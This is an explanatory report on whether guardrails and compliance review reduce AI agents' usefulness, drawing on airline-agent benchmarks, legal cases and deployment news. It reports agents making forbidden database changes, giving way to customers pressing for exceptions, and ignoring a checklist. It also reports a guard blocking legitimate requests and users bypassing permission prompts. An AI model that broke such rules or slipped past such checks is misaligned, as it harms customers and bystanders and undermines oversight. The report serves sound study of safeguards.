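# Do safety guardrails make AI agents less useful? Restriction, task performance and the safety-washing critique of compliance review

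## What AI agents, guardrails and compliance review are

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a database or a command line. Unlike a chatbot, which can tell a traveller what it costs to change a ticket, an agent can make the change. Companies now use agents in customer support, healthcare and software development, and they limit what those agents may do. A guardrail is any measure that stops, changes or holds back what an agent would otherwise do. In compliance review, a company's legal, privacy, security and risk staff decide whether and how the company may use an agent, and usually which guardrails the agent gets.

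People disagree about whether the limits are worthwhile. Critics say that they make agents much less useful and often protect the company more than anyone else. The harshest critics speak of safety-washing, which means presenting a product, practice or company as safer, or more concerned with safety, than it is. Defenders reply that nobody can rely on an agent that can issue refunds or delete records without any limits. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, call the loss of usefulness a common objection to guardrails. Researchers can test this objection.

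### One request, from message to tool call

The word "agent" has no standard definition. Hong and colleagues use it for language models that can call tools. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, also requires some independent planning over several steps. It distinguishes an agent's action-space, the range of actions open to it, from its autonomy, which is how much it may do before a person must review or approve its work. Action-space depends mostly on the agent's tools. An agent whose only tool sends payments, with nobody watching, has a tiny action-space but a lot of autonomy. An agent that can operate a whole computer but needs approval for every click has a large action-space and very little autonomy.

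One example is the airline customer-service agent in *τ²-Bench*, a widely used test by Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025). The airline is fictional, with 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent has six tools that read the database, six that change it, and a written policy. It is tested on 50 tasks in which a second language model plays the customer.

Suppose a customer asks an airline's AI agent to cancel a flight because of a party. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a similar test request, in which the customer cites a social event and keeps pressing for an exception. The message goes into the model's context (the text the model works from), along with the airline's policy and a description of each tool. On each turn the model can either send a message or make one tool call, which asks a tool to carry out an action. The policy requires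 a user ID, a reservation ID and a reason for cancelling, so the agent asks for whatever is missing. It then calls `get_reservation_details`, one of the tools that *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) lists for this agent. The booking system returns the record, and the surrounding software adds it to the context for the model's next turn.

Under the policy, the agent must transfer the case to a human if the customer has already flown any part of the trip. Otherwise it may cancel if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or travel insurance covers the reason. The insurance covers health and weather, so a party does not count. If the customer has an uninsured economy ticket from last month, the agent has to refuse, however often the customer asks. If the customer has a business ticket, the agent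 lists the details, waits for an explicit "yes", and outputs a call to `cancel_reservation` with the reservation's ID. The booking system then runs the call and cancels the reservation.

The booking system would have run that call for the economy ticket too. The agent's policy states that "The API does not check that cancellation rules are met" (the API is the interface the agent uses to reach the booking system). Only the model's own reading of the rules prevents a forbidden cancellation, and that reading fails fairly often. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran the same airline tasks with no added safeguards. In 58 of 300 conversations, the agent changed the database when the task called for no change.

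Im used models from the GPT-4.1 family, which are now old, and many of the airline tasks deliberately invite violations, so 19% is not a fair estimate for a new agent in ordinary service. Newer models do much better on these tasks. In *XYEval* (2026), five recent models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had success rates of 84% to 90%, but these fell to between 42% and 64% when the simulated customers made misleading suggestions.

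### Where each guardrail acts

A company can step in at several points on the way from the customer's message to the cancelled seat.

- Compliance review acts before any customer writes in, when staff decide, for example, that the agent may look up and change bookings but may not cancel them.
- A trained refusal acts inside the model, whose developer has taught it to decline certain requests, such as one for another passenger's travel details.
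- A rule acts between the agent and the booking system, as ordinary code that rejects a `cancel_reservation` call unless the record meets one of the policy's conditions.
- A guard model, a separate model that judges an agent's actions before they run, reads the proposed cancellation and passes or blocks it, with some errors in both directions.
- Human approval holds the cancellation behind a permission prompt until an employee agrees to it.
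- A cap on autonomy limits how much the agent may do alone, for instance one cancellation per conversation before a person takes over.

The airline's policy requires a "yes" from the customer, which is a weaker safeguard than approval by an employee. Asking the customer protects against misunderstandings, but a customer who wants a refund that the rules forbid will say yes.

Burt, Maietta and Posniewski use "guardrail" more narrowly in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*. They mean only the filters around a model that catch bad outputs, and they treat testing and monitoring as separate work. (They work for Luminos.AI, which sells AI governance, so they have an interest in arguing that guardrails are not enough.) The broad sense is more useful for measuring how much restrictions reduce an agent's usefulness, because a customer who can't get a legitimate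 cancellation is equally stuck whether a filter, a rule or an absent employee stopped it.

The airline's written policy is also a limit, but a soft one, because it works only if the model follows it. Hong and colleagues tested agents on requirements that code could have enforced but that appeared only in the agents' instructions. Across three benchmarks and several set-ups, agents broke at least one such requirement in 20% to 78% of runs. The 78% figure comes from tasks in which the simulated user was trying to cause a violation.

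### Three ways to count

Whether a guardrail makes an agent less useful depends on the measure, and three are common. The task success rate is the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes. The violation rate is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks a stated rule, whether or not it finishes. The safe success rate is the share of tasks the agent completes without breaking a rule.

Let S be 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, and let V be 1 for a task with a broken rule and 0 otherwise. Over a set of tasks, the task success rate is the average of S, the violation rate is the average of V, and the safe success rate is the average of S × (1 − V). *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024), a test of browser agents from IBM, calls the safe success rate "Completion under Policy", and *SafePred* (2026) calls it "Success under Policy". Levy and colleagues found that three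 agents completed 24.3% of tasks on average but only 15.0% without a violation, so about 38% of the completed tasks had a broken rule. Those agents were weak by today's standards, and the gap may not be the same size for current agents.

An invented example shows how the rates can diverge. An airline gives its agent 100 legitimate tasks, first without a guardrail and then with one. Assume the agent breaks no rules in the tasks it fails to complete.

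| Invented figures | Without guardrail | With guardrail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks completed | 80 | 72 |
| Completed tasks in which the agent broke a rule | 15 | 0 |
| Task success rate | 80% | 72% |
| Violation rate | 15% | 0% |
| Safe success rate | 65% | 72% |

Plain success falls by 8 points and safe success rises by 7, so a critic and a defender could use correct numbers from this table to reach opposite conclusions about whether the agent became less useful.

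The choice between plain success and safe success depends on how bad a broken rule is. Suppose each completed task is worth one unit to the airline and each broken rule takes away *c* units. The agent is then worth 80 − 15*c* without the guardrail and 72 with it, so the guardrail is worth using once *c* exceeds 8/15, a bit more than half the value of a completed task. Plain success sets *c* at zero, and safe success sets it at one, as if a violation only cancelled out the benefit of the task. A value of one is about right for a skipped confirmation that did no damage, but much too lenient for a leaked passenger list. If *c* is 10, the agent is worth −70 without the guardrail and still 72 with it.

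The table also doesn't show how the 72 came about. All 65 clean completions may have survived, with the agent finding a permitted way to finish 7 of the other 15 tasks. Or the agent may have found a permitted way to finish 12 of the 15, while the guardrail wrongly stopped 5 of the 65 tasks that had been fine. In the second case, five customers with good requests got nothing. Harmless actions that a guardrail stops are called false blocks, and a study has to count them separately because the total doesn't show them.

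Many tasks in real benchmarks are requests that the agent should refuse, and a correct refusal counts as a success. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) sorts the 50 airline tasks into 24 in which the agent must prevent a forbidden change and 26 in which it must complete a permitted one. Its GPT 5.4 agent succeeded on 64.0% of all the tasks with no guardrail and 57.5% with ToolGuard, a set of coded checks on the tools. With ToolGuard, success on permitted changes fell by about half, from 43.3% to 21.2%, while success on the tasks that called for refusal rose from 86.5% to 96.9%. The losses on permitted changes lowered the overall score by about 11 points, and the better refusals raised it by about 5.

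Two other guardrails instead raised the same agent's overall success to 71.0% and 77.5%, although Kang and colleagues built the one that reached 77.5%. Scores on these airline tasks also vary a lot with the set-up (compare the scores of 84% to 90% above), so comparisons within one study are more informative than the absolute scores.

A plain success score can err the other way and count a run as a success when the agent broke a rule. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) reuses the airline tasks and scores an agent on the final state of the database and the facts it told the customer. A model also judges whether the agent complied with the policy, but this judgement doesn't count towards the score. An agent can therefore skip a required check, happen to reach the right result and get full marks. Im cites a study by Rabinovich and colleagues that found such hidden violations in 8% to 17% of the database changes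 that airline agents made.

An agent can also obey its prohibitions and still fail the task. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested sixteen systems on customer-management tasks at Salesforce. On tasks with explicit prohibitions, the systems respected the prohibitions in 91.2% of trials but met all of the task's requirements in only 66.8%. On tasks without prohibitions, they met all the requirements in 82.1%. This doesn't show that the prohibitions caused the lower figure, because the two groups contain different tasks and the ones with prohibitions may be harder.

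Outside a benchmark there is no answer key, and companies often use another model to grade the transcripts. Im had two people confirm that the agent made a forbidden change in 11 conversations. A small model judge passed all 11, apparently because the conversations ended politely. The strongest judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 6. When it was also given the policy document, it failed all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the human reviewers considered entirely correct. A company's own figures for safe success may therefore depend as much on its choice of judge as on its agent.

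### Cost and harm are separate questions

Arguments about guardrails tend to confuse whether a restriction lowers the agent's performance with whether the review that imposed it reduces harm. Running the agent with and without the restriction answers the first question. The second is harder because it depends on what would have gone wrong without the review, and for whom.

The violation rate counts every violation equally, regardless of who is harmed. When the airline's agent wrongly cancels an economy ticket, the airline loses money and the customer is better off, whereas when it cancels a booking for someone who doesn't own it, a stranger loses a seat. A review that produced only rules against wrongful refunds could therefore bring violations down to zero and still deserve the criticism that it protects only the company.

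Whether a restriction prevents violations does not determine whether it lowers task success. When Hong and colleagues enforced the airline's checkable rules in code, the share of a GPT-5 agent's runs that broke those rules fell from 20% to zero, which was guaranteed because the code rejects every call that would break them. Task success went from 68% to 70%, a difference well within chance. In the test by Kang and colleagues, ToolGuard also prevented violations but greatly reduced task success.

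Compliance review may block legitimate actions and prevent few forbidden ones. Im had a model check each database change before it was made and found no significant drop in forbidden changes. In one retail conversation, the checker rejected a legitimate order change five times because the software had cut off the part of the record that showed the order's status, and the customer never got the change.

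A review that ends in a signed document and leaves the agent's tools unchanged may do neither good nor harm. Burt and colleagues warn that a company whose safety strategy stops at guardrails may be "managing appearances", and the same goes for a company whose strategy stops at the review. After such a review the agent is as useful as before, so measuring its performance wouldn't reveal the problem. A drop in usefulness is equally poor evidence of safety-washing, because ToolGuard halved the permitted changes the agent made but also prevented forbidden ones.

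## How legal and compliance review decides what an agent may do

Compliance review comes before the other guardrails because it decides which of them an agent will have. In several documents, including *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance*, Microsoft describes how it governs the agents its own staff use. IMDA's guidance covers similar ground for any organisation that wants to deploy agents, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), a legal analysis, sets out twelve compliance steps for agents in Europe. The details differ, but a review generally begins with intake, followed by a risk rating, a set of required controls and a sign-off, and is repeated when the agent changes.

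The fictional airline's agent is a convenient example of how autonomy gets lost along the way. The decisions about it below are invented.

### From intake to fresh review

At intake, the team that wants the agent describes it to the reviewers. *AI Agents Under EU Law* treats an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects as the basic task at this stage. Reviewers then identify the laws that each action triggers. This is quick for the airline agent, which has twelve tools. A reviewer can see that reading a passenger's profile raises data-protection questions and that cancelling a booking raises consumer-law ones.

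Reviewers cannot list everything an agent with a browser or a command line might do, because either tool lets it do nearly anything an employee could do at the keyboard. The easy solution is to replace the open-ended tool with a few narrow ones, so a general-purpose agent can lose most of its action space before anyone has identified a specific danger.

Reviewers then rate the risk. Microsoft's slides on managing agents place agents on a scale from simple to advanced. At the low-risk end, agents only retrieve information and work inside Microsoft 365, the company's office software. At the high-risk end, they act autonomously and reach people through several internal and external channels. The slides' risk assessment has five headings: data, compliance (which covers legal, privacy and regulatory review), security, identity and responsible AI. IMDA's shorter list includes the scope of the agent's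 actions, whether they are reversible, and how much autonomy the agent has.

Both schemes treat autonomy as a source of risk. That is reasonable, but it also means a team can easily lower its rating by asking for less autonomy. An airline agent that only looks up bookings would pass easily, and a team with a launch date may well settle for that version. The agent then can't cancel a flight, even though no reviewer refused to allow it.

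A rating helps only if the reviewers act on it. Microsoft's *Pillar 3*, guidance for companies adopting agents, describes organisations at the lowest level of maturity as treating all agents the same regardless of purpose or risk. Microsoft suggests that agents for internal productivity might need lighter controls than agents that deal with customers or make decisions.

Reviewers then attach controls. IMDA's framework, as the trade publication FutureCIO summarises it, covers limits on autonomy and on access to tools and data, plus checkpoints that require a person's approval. Different reviewers tend to add different controls. At the airline, the privacy reviewer might hide passengers' contact details from the agent, the security reviewer might stop it sending email, and the lawyer might want an employee to approve every refund. Each of these seems reasonable on its own, but together they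 let the agent find the booking without letting it fix the problem or write to the passenger.

Somebody then has to accept the remaining risk, and some companies may also want outside assurance. VentureBeat quoted Rajiv Dattani, co-founder of the AI Underwriting Corporation, whose certification standard for agents helps companies insure themselves against the harm an agent causes. Dattani said that companies already have the data agents need, but lack the compliance, the safeguards and above all the institutional trust. He sells certification, so he is likely to see the problem this way. If the person signing off lacks that trust, they can approve something smaller than the team requested, such as a pilot with a few customers, or an agent that drafts replies for an employee to send. Expanding the pilot then requires another signature.

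Approval also goes out of date. Microsoft regularly assesses privacy in all its applications, including high-impact agents, and its legal and compliance teams adjust their assessments as laws change. An agent can also change when the company updates the model or adds a tool, or when its behaviour shifts without any deliberate change. *AI Agents Under EU Law* calls this last problem behavioural drift and concludes that a high-risk agent with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the essential requirements of the EU's AI Act.

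If every new model requires another round of assessments, a team may stay on the old one. Newer models do much better on the airline tasks, so an airline that kept its old model to preserve its approval would have a less capable agent, and quite possibly one that breaks more rules.

### The legal reasons for caution

Companies that use agents do face legal risk, though the laws that people cite most often demand less than many reviews impose.

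The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page on the site explained that Air Canada did not allow this, and the airline refused the refund. It argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, understood this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument remarkable. Rivers held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot, and ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88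 in damages.

This small-claims ruling doesn't bind higher courts, and the sum was trivial, but a reviewer could reasonably take two warnings from it. Air Canada lost even though the chatbot's answer linked to the correct policy, so a link or disclaimer next to a wrong answer may offer little protection. Rivers also applied a negligence test, asking whether the airline had taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Test records would therefore give a company evidence to show a tribunal, and if it can't test its agent's answers on some topic, it has a reason to stop the agent from answering questions about it.

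California has since passed a law, AB 316, that bars a version of Air Canada's argument. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, announced the law in October 2025, and it was in the state's Civil Code by January 2026. Under FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Other defences remain available, including evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and other people's share of the fault. Lawyers writing on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, call the ban "narrow but targeted".

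AB 316 stops a company from using an agent's autonomy as a defence, so each extra permission adds to what the company may be liable for. The law doesn't forbid autonomy or require anyone to approve what an agent does. Companies can still argue that they couldn't have foreseen a harm, which may make reviewers more cautious than the law intends. If a reviewer writes down a danger and permits the action anyway, the company has a record that it foresaw the harm, whereas removing the permission leaves no such record.

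The EU's AI Act includes a duty of human oversight, but that duty is not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most obligations for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for systems covered by EU product-safety law. Legislators cited the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay.

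The duty also covers fewer agents than people often assume. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that agents are not a separate category under the Act, and that the oversight duty applies to an agent only if it counts as high-risk. An agent that changes flight bookings probably does not count as high-risk. Since August 2026 it has had to follow transparency rules for AI systems that interact with people, but these hardly limit its autonomy.

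Where the duty will apply, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, override or reverse its output, and stop it, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended. They must also stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The article requires people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it only for remote biometric identification, where two people must do so, with some exceptions. A company that cites the AI Act as its reason for making an employee approve each of its agent's tool calls is therefore going well beyond what the article requires.

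According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), draft guidelines from the Commission confirm that having a human in the loop does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough either if the provider otherwise promotes them. Companies that use high-risk systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, which predates the 2026 amendments.

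One transitional rule may unintentionally make agents less useful. High-risk systems already in use before the new dates are exempt from the duties unless their design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A company with an approved agent would then have a legal reason to leave it unchanged, in addition to the cost of another review.

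### The argument that review strips agents of autonomy

Critics think the problem lies more in reviewers' incentives than in the law. Reviewers have to answer for approving an agent that leaks a passenger list, but not for restricting an agent so tightly that it can't cancel a flight.

Suppose letting the airline's agent cancel flights on its own is worth *B* dollars a year but carries a chance *p* of an incident that costs the airline *L*. The airline gains on average if *B* is greater than *pL*. Now suppose the reviewer feels a fraction *a* of the loss as blame and a fraction *b* of the benefit as credit. The reviewer will agree only if *bB* is greater than *apL*, which means the benefit must be more than *a*/*b* times the expected loss.

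Suppose, using invented numbers, that *B* is $200,000, *p* is 2% and *L* is $2 million. The expected loss is $40,000, so the permission would leave the airline $160,000 a year better off. A reviewer who expects ten times as much blame as credit would need a benefit of at least $400,000, and so would refuse the permission.

An agent loses more permissions when several reviewers can each restrict it. Suppose there are five reviewers, one for each of Microsoft's five headings, and each leaves a given permission untouched nine times out of ten. If they decide independently, the permission survives all five with a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The agent would lose about four permissions in ten even though each reviewer approves almost everything.

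Limits also tend to stay. One person can add a limit after a bad week, but to remove it someone has to sign a statement that the agent is safe without it, which again exposes the signer to blame. A year without incidents doesn't help the case for removal, because it looks like proof that the limit works. So restrictions that made sense for a weak model can stay in place for several later generations of models.

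These incentives probably exist in some companies, but the argument is a prediction about how reviewers behave. Testing it would require a company's records of which permissions teams requested, which they got and which limits anyone later lifted. The argument also assumes that every limit makes an agent less useful, but the coded checks in the tests by Hong and colleagues removed the violations they targeted with no measurable loss of task success. A company can also change the incentives, for example by having the executive who benefits from the agent also sign for its risks.

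### The comparison with OpenClaw

The example critics cite most often is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that the Austrian software engineer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. According to Fortune (2026), it runs on the user's own computer and connects to messaging apps, email and calendars so that it can answer routine messages or make reservations. Tech Brew described it as giving a language model full control of a computer, with no default guardrails. It had millions of users by May 2026, according to The Verge's article *If Google can't make AI agents useful, maybe no one can* (Field, 2026).

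*I built an OpenClaw AI agent to do my job for me*, a journalist's first-person account reposted by Briefly, concludes that the AI giants had promised useful agents for more than a year but were "too squeamish and cost-sensitive" to release one. On this view, one developer with no compliance department delivered what companies with thousands of staff had held back.

The large firms reacted quickly. OpenAI hired Steinberger in February 2026 (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). Fortune listed Alibaba Cloud, Tencent Cloud, ByteDance's Volcano Engine, JD.com and Baidu among the Chinese providers that had embraced OpenClaw or a spin-off within weeks. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that every company needs an OpenClaw strategy and introduced NemoClaw, a software bundle meant to make such agents more reliable and secure. Axios' *Welcome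 to the AI agent arms race* (2026) described Anthropic, Nvidia, Perplexity and others as fast-tracking agents that businesses would find easier to accept.

Google followed in May with Gemini Spark, an agent that runs in the cloud and works across Google's services. It planned to add more than 30 outside partners. Google released Spark to trusted testers first, with a beta for American subscribers to its Ultra plan due a week later. Field was surprised that Google had taken so long.

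Many employers restricted agents instead. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Chinese government agencies and state-owned enterprises had warned staff not to install OpenClaw on office devices. In May the site's *SAP Blocks OpenClaw, Anthropic Talks With UK Chip Startup* (2026) reported that SAP, the German business-software company, was moving to keep unauthorised agents away from corporate data. SAP sells its own agents, so security may not have been its only motive.

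Steinberger told Bloomberg that an employee at some American companies might lose their job for using OpenClaw, while an employee at many Chinese companies might lose it for not using it (Ghaffary, 2026, *Interview with the founder of OpenClaw*). He said one Chinese company had shown him a table listing what each employee had automated that day. He thought neither approach was perfect but believed others could learn from a greater appetite for risk.

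He did not blame lawyers for the caution, however. He told Ghaffary that no company could yet release such an agent to the general public because some key problems remained unsolved. For instance, a work agent has to be able to consult a personal one without private information or company data leaking between them. He also said that users forgive faults in an open-source preview, and that a product handling real work data takes much longer to refine.

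So OpenClaw is weaker evidence than it looks. Its popularity shows that people wanted an agent with few limits, but user numbers don't measure how many tasks it completed, or how many it completed without damage. Its success also has other possible explanations. Field credits its integration with tools people already used, and the underlying models had improved a lot. Steinberger recalled that the coding agents he first tried, a year before the interview, succeeded only about 30% of the time.

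### The reply: some of the risk belongs to other people

A person who installs OpenClaw on a laptop accepts a risk to that laptop, but the agent can also read and answer messages from friends and colleagues who never agreed to any risk. Airline passengers haven't agreed to one either, and most will never know which model has access to their bookings. Defenders of review argue that somebody has to protect these people, and that enthusiasts are badly placed to do it.

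Security researchers warned that some of the packages OpenClaw users shared with one another contained malware, according to Built In's *What Is OpenAI Getting From the OpenClaw Deal?*. An individual who installs one may lose their own files, but an employee who installs one on an office computer may expose every customer record the computer can reach. In a Bloomberg column, *OpenClaw Might Be a Security Nightmare for OpenAI*, Olson (2026) predicted that making this kind of agent secure enough for business could take longer than the market realised.

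Counting harm to outsiders changes the result of the invented airline example. Suppose the incident that costs the airline $2 million also costs its passengers $10 million in stolen identities and missed flights. At a 2% chance, the passengers' expected loss is $200,000 a year. Adding the airline's $40,000 brings the total to $240,000, which is more than the $200,000 benefit, so refusing the permission is now the right decision. The reviewer who refused out of fear of blame made the right decision for a bad reason, while the product manager who counted only the airline's money would have made the wrong one.

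Liability is supposed to make companies take such losses into account, and the Moffatt decision made an airline pay for one. But that pressure can be weak, because few customers would spend months in a dispute over $650. Review can protect people who rarely go to court.

But this defence covers only the limits that protect outsiders, and many limits do not. After a case like Moffatt's, an airline could connect its chatbot to the real fare rules and test its answers, which would help both the airline and its passengers. Or it could forbid the chatbot to discuss refunds, which would be cheaper and end the legal risk just as well, but would leave the next bereaved passenger with no help from the chatbot. Both fixes would look the same on a reviewer's list of closed issues. The charge of safety-washing, which has its own section, partly concerns whether companies mostly choose the cheaper fix.

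### Measuring delay, adoption and unapproved use

Surveys can record how long approval takes, how many companies regularly use agents and how many employees use unapproved tools. But even a careful survey cannot show that review causes low adoption.

Banks and hospitals review heavily and adopt slowly, but they also have more to lose from a mistake, and this could explain both. Adoption can also affect how often companies complain about review, because a company that never tried to put agents into real use has no complaint to report. The keenest adopters may therefore name compliance as an obstacle most often. Managers may also blame review for a project that failed because the agent wasn't good enough.

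Unapproved use is even harder to measure because employees have good reason to hide it. An employee who admits to it may be avoiding a slow review or may prefer another product. The bans on OpenClaw suggest that employers expected staff to install it, but we can't infer from them how many did.

Records of what people do are better evidence than their answers to questions. Some of these records come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default used to ask users to approve many of its commands. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and that 62% of users had either used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about a type of command. Gusto, a payroll-software company, adopted automatic checking because prompt fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass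 checks entirely. These users were avoiding prompts rather than a compliance department, but the figures show that many people will get round a limit that interrupts them, leaving the company with less protection than its policy suggests.

As evidence of usefulness, Anthropic also reports that among team and enterprise customers who adopted automatic checking, people using it submitted about 25% more pull requests (finished code changes offered for colleagues to check). This figure has the same weakness as a survey, since early adopters were probably the heaviest users already, and more pull requests need not mean more useful work.

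### Automatic checking in Claude Code, on hold for enterprises

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Code would default to auto mode, in which a classifier judges each action instead of the user approving it. The change took effect on 14 August for new sessions on individual and team plans. Auto mode stayed optional for enterprise customers and for those who reach Claude through its API or through cloud providers such as Amazon and Google, "giving admins time to review the change". Yet in Anthropic's reported tests, auto mode had matched or outperformed manual approval on every measure of safety.

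If those tests are right, the customers with the most formal review kept the less safe setting for longer. Caution here meant staying with risks the company had already approved, even if the alternative was safer. An administrator who did nothing would have left employees clicking through prompts as before.

The administrators had some good reasons to review auto mode first. Anthropic sells the product and reported the results itself, although outside firms designed some of the tests. Its experiment comparing people with the classifier used paid testers in a special environment rather than a company's own systems. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Auto mode also sets aside any existing permission rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, so enabling it would change a configuration that some companies had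 already reviewed. At the time of the announcement, only individual and team customers had stopped paying for the extra computation the classifier needs.

Review could also end in approval without a long delay. Enterprise administrators could use central settings to make auto mode the default for everyone or to disable it. Garner Health, a healthcare company, used these settings to turn auto mode on for all 550 employees.

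Anthropic planned to make auto mode the default for enterprises too within about a month, which would have been early September. On 22 October it announced the same default for most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans from the following week, and promised to email enterprise administrators before their organisations switched. That update covers Claude's apps in general, so it doesn't show whether enterprise users of Claude Code had already switched. The staggered dates could provide better evidence than any survey. If output and harmful actions changed after 14 August on the individual and team plans but not among enterprise customers, the new default would be the likely cause, and the difference would be an estimate of how the extra weeks of review affected both.

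## Rules that block or require particular actions

Suppose reviewers decide that an airline's agent must not cancel a trip the customer has partly flown. That rule can go in the agent's written instructions or be enforced in code. Either approach can lower task success, and in published tests the loss ranges from nothing measurable to more than half of the tasks the agent would otherwise complete.

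### The same rule in the instructions and in code

Hong and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, illustrate coded rules with a tool called `cancel_ticket`. Normally the tool takes only a ticket number. Their stricter version also requires a customer ID, so that the code can check who owns the ticket. With a second check for flown flights, the tool might look like this:

```
def cancel_ticket(user_id, ticket_id):
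    ticket = bookings[ticket_id]
    if ticket.user != user_id:
        return "Blocked: this ticket belongs to another customer."
    if ticket.any_flight_flown:
        return "Blocked: part of this trip has been flown. Transfer to a human."
    cancel(ticket)
    return "Cancelled."
```

A customer who has flown the outward leg might ask to cancel the whole trip, which the rule forbids. If the rule appears only in the instructions, the model has to remember it, look up the flight's status and refuse even if the customer argues. If code enforces the rule, a forbidden call changes nothing in the database. The agent gets a message back as the result of its call and can transfer the customer on its next turn.

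The check is only as reliable as the facts it uses. In this design the agent supplies the customer ID, so a caller who convinces the agent that they are somebody else will pass. *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of this problem by building each check from the booking system's own records and a log of earlier events, so the agent can't satisfy a rule merely by stating that the customer agreed.

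*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) measured how much the form of a rule matters. An agent worked through ten-step purchasing projects and had to carry out each step once, in a permitted order, unless the user clearly ordered a redo. Some messages were traps that casually mentioned a finished step. The open model Qwen3-235B completed 38% of projects without an error when it had only its instructions and the conversation. An accurate checklist in every turn raised this to 55%, and a direct instruction in every turn (such as "already done") raised it to 84%. When code also blocked any action that broke the rules, it rose to 98%.

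In one failure, the agent repeated a step after noting that it was "already marked DONE in the checklist, but we proceed". When the model reasoned before each turn, the differences shrank and code had no significant advantage over the direct instructions. Stronger models may therefore need the code less often.

### Six kinds of coded rule

Hong and colleagues sort coded rules into six kinds, with an airline agent as the example.

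- An input check examines a tool call's details before it runs, as when the code confirms who owns a ticket.
- A fixed format rejects any output that is neither a well-formed tool call nor a message to the customer.
- A required order blocks every other tool until the agent has, for instance, verified the customer's identity.
- An information-flow limit controls where data can go, for example by keeping other passengers' details from reaching the agent.
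- A user confirmation makes the software ask the customer to agree, so the model can't skip the question.
- A set reply shows the customer a prewritten summary after a cancellation instead of one the model composes.

To find out how many real requirements these could cover, they first needed requirements precise enough to check, and they found few. Of 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security, 49 gave the agent no safety rules at all. Another 19 gave only goals such as "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill", without explaining what counts as unsafe. Only five stated checkable rules for the agent as a whole, all for agents with a narrow job.

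They used two of the five, the airline tasks and CAR-bench, which tests a voice assistant in a car. They added MedAgentBench, which tests an assistant for medical records. MedAgentBench had no safety policy, so they had language models write one.

Coded rules could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%), including 42 of 51 for the airline, 17 of 18 for the car and 34 of 57 for medical records. Simple checks (input checks, fixed formats, confirmations or set replies) were enough for 88 of the 93 (95%). The other five, all medical, needed a set order or a limit on information flow.

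The 74% is a judgement about what code could do. Hong and colleagues left out ten of the medical rules they had counted as enforceable because coding them takes expert knowledge, such as the right dosage units for each drug. The figure also comes from only three policies, one of them artificial. Still, a company with a narrow agent can probably turn most of its written policy into ordinary software checks.

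### What the rules did to task success

Hong and colleagues then ran the agents with and without coded rules. The instructions included the written policy in both cases, so the experiment compares instructions alone with instructions plus code. In the runs without coded rules, the same checks recorded violations but let the calls through.

| Tasks and model | Runs with a violation, no coded rules | Success, no coded rules | Success, coded rules | p-value for success |
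| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline (50 tasks), GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% | 0.18 |
| Airline (50 tasks), GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% | 1.00 |
| Car assistant (100 tasks), GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% | below 0.01 |
| Medical records (300 tasks), GPT-5, eight narrow tools | 23% | 59% | 67% | below 0.01 |
| Medical records (300 tasks), GPT-5, two general tools | 39% | 64% | 67% | 0.27 |

Coded rules necessarily cut violations to 0% in every row, so the open question was whether they changed task success. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the rules had no effect. Only the gains for the car assistant and for the medical agent with narrow tools are statistically significant. On the airline tasks, GPT-4o completed six more tasks with the rules, and GPT-5 completed one more.

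The medical agent has two rows because it had two starting points. One gave it two general tools that could send any request to the records system. The other gave it eight narrow tools, one for each type of request, and Hong and colleagues added the coded rules to these. Before they added any rules, the agent scored five points higher with the general tools, so the significant gain may partly make up for a loss from narrowing the tools. They don't report a test of the five-point difference.

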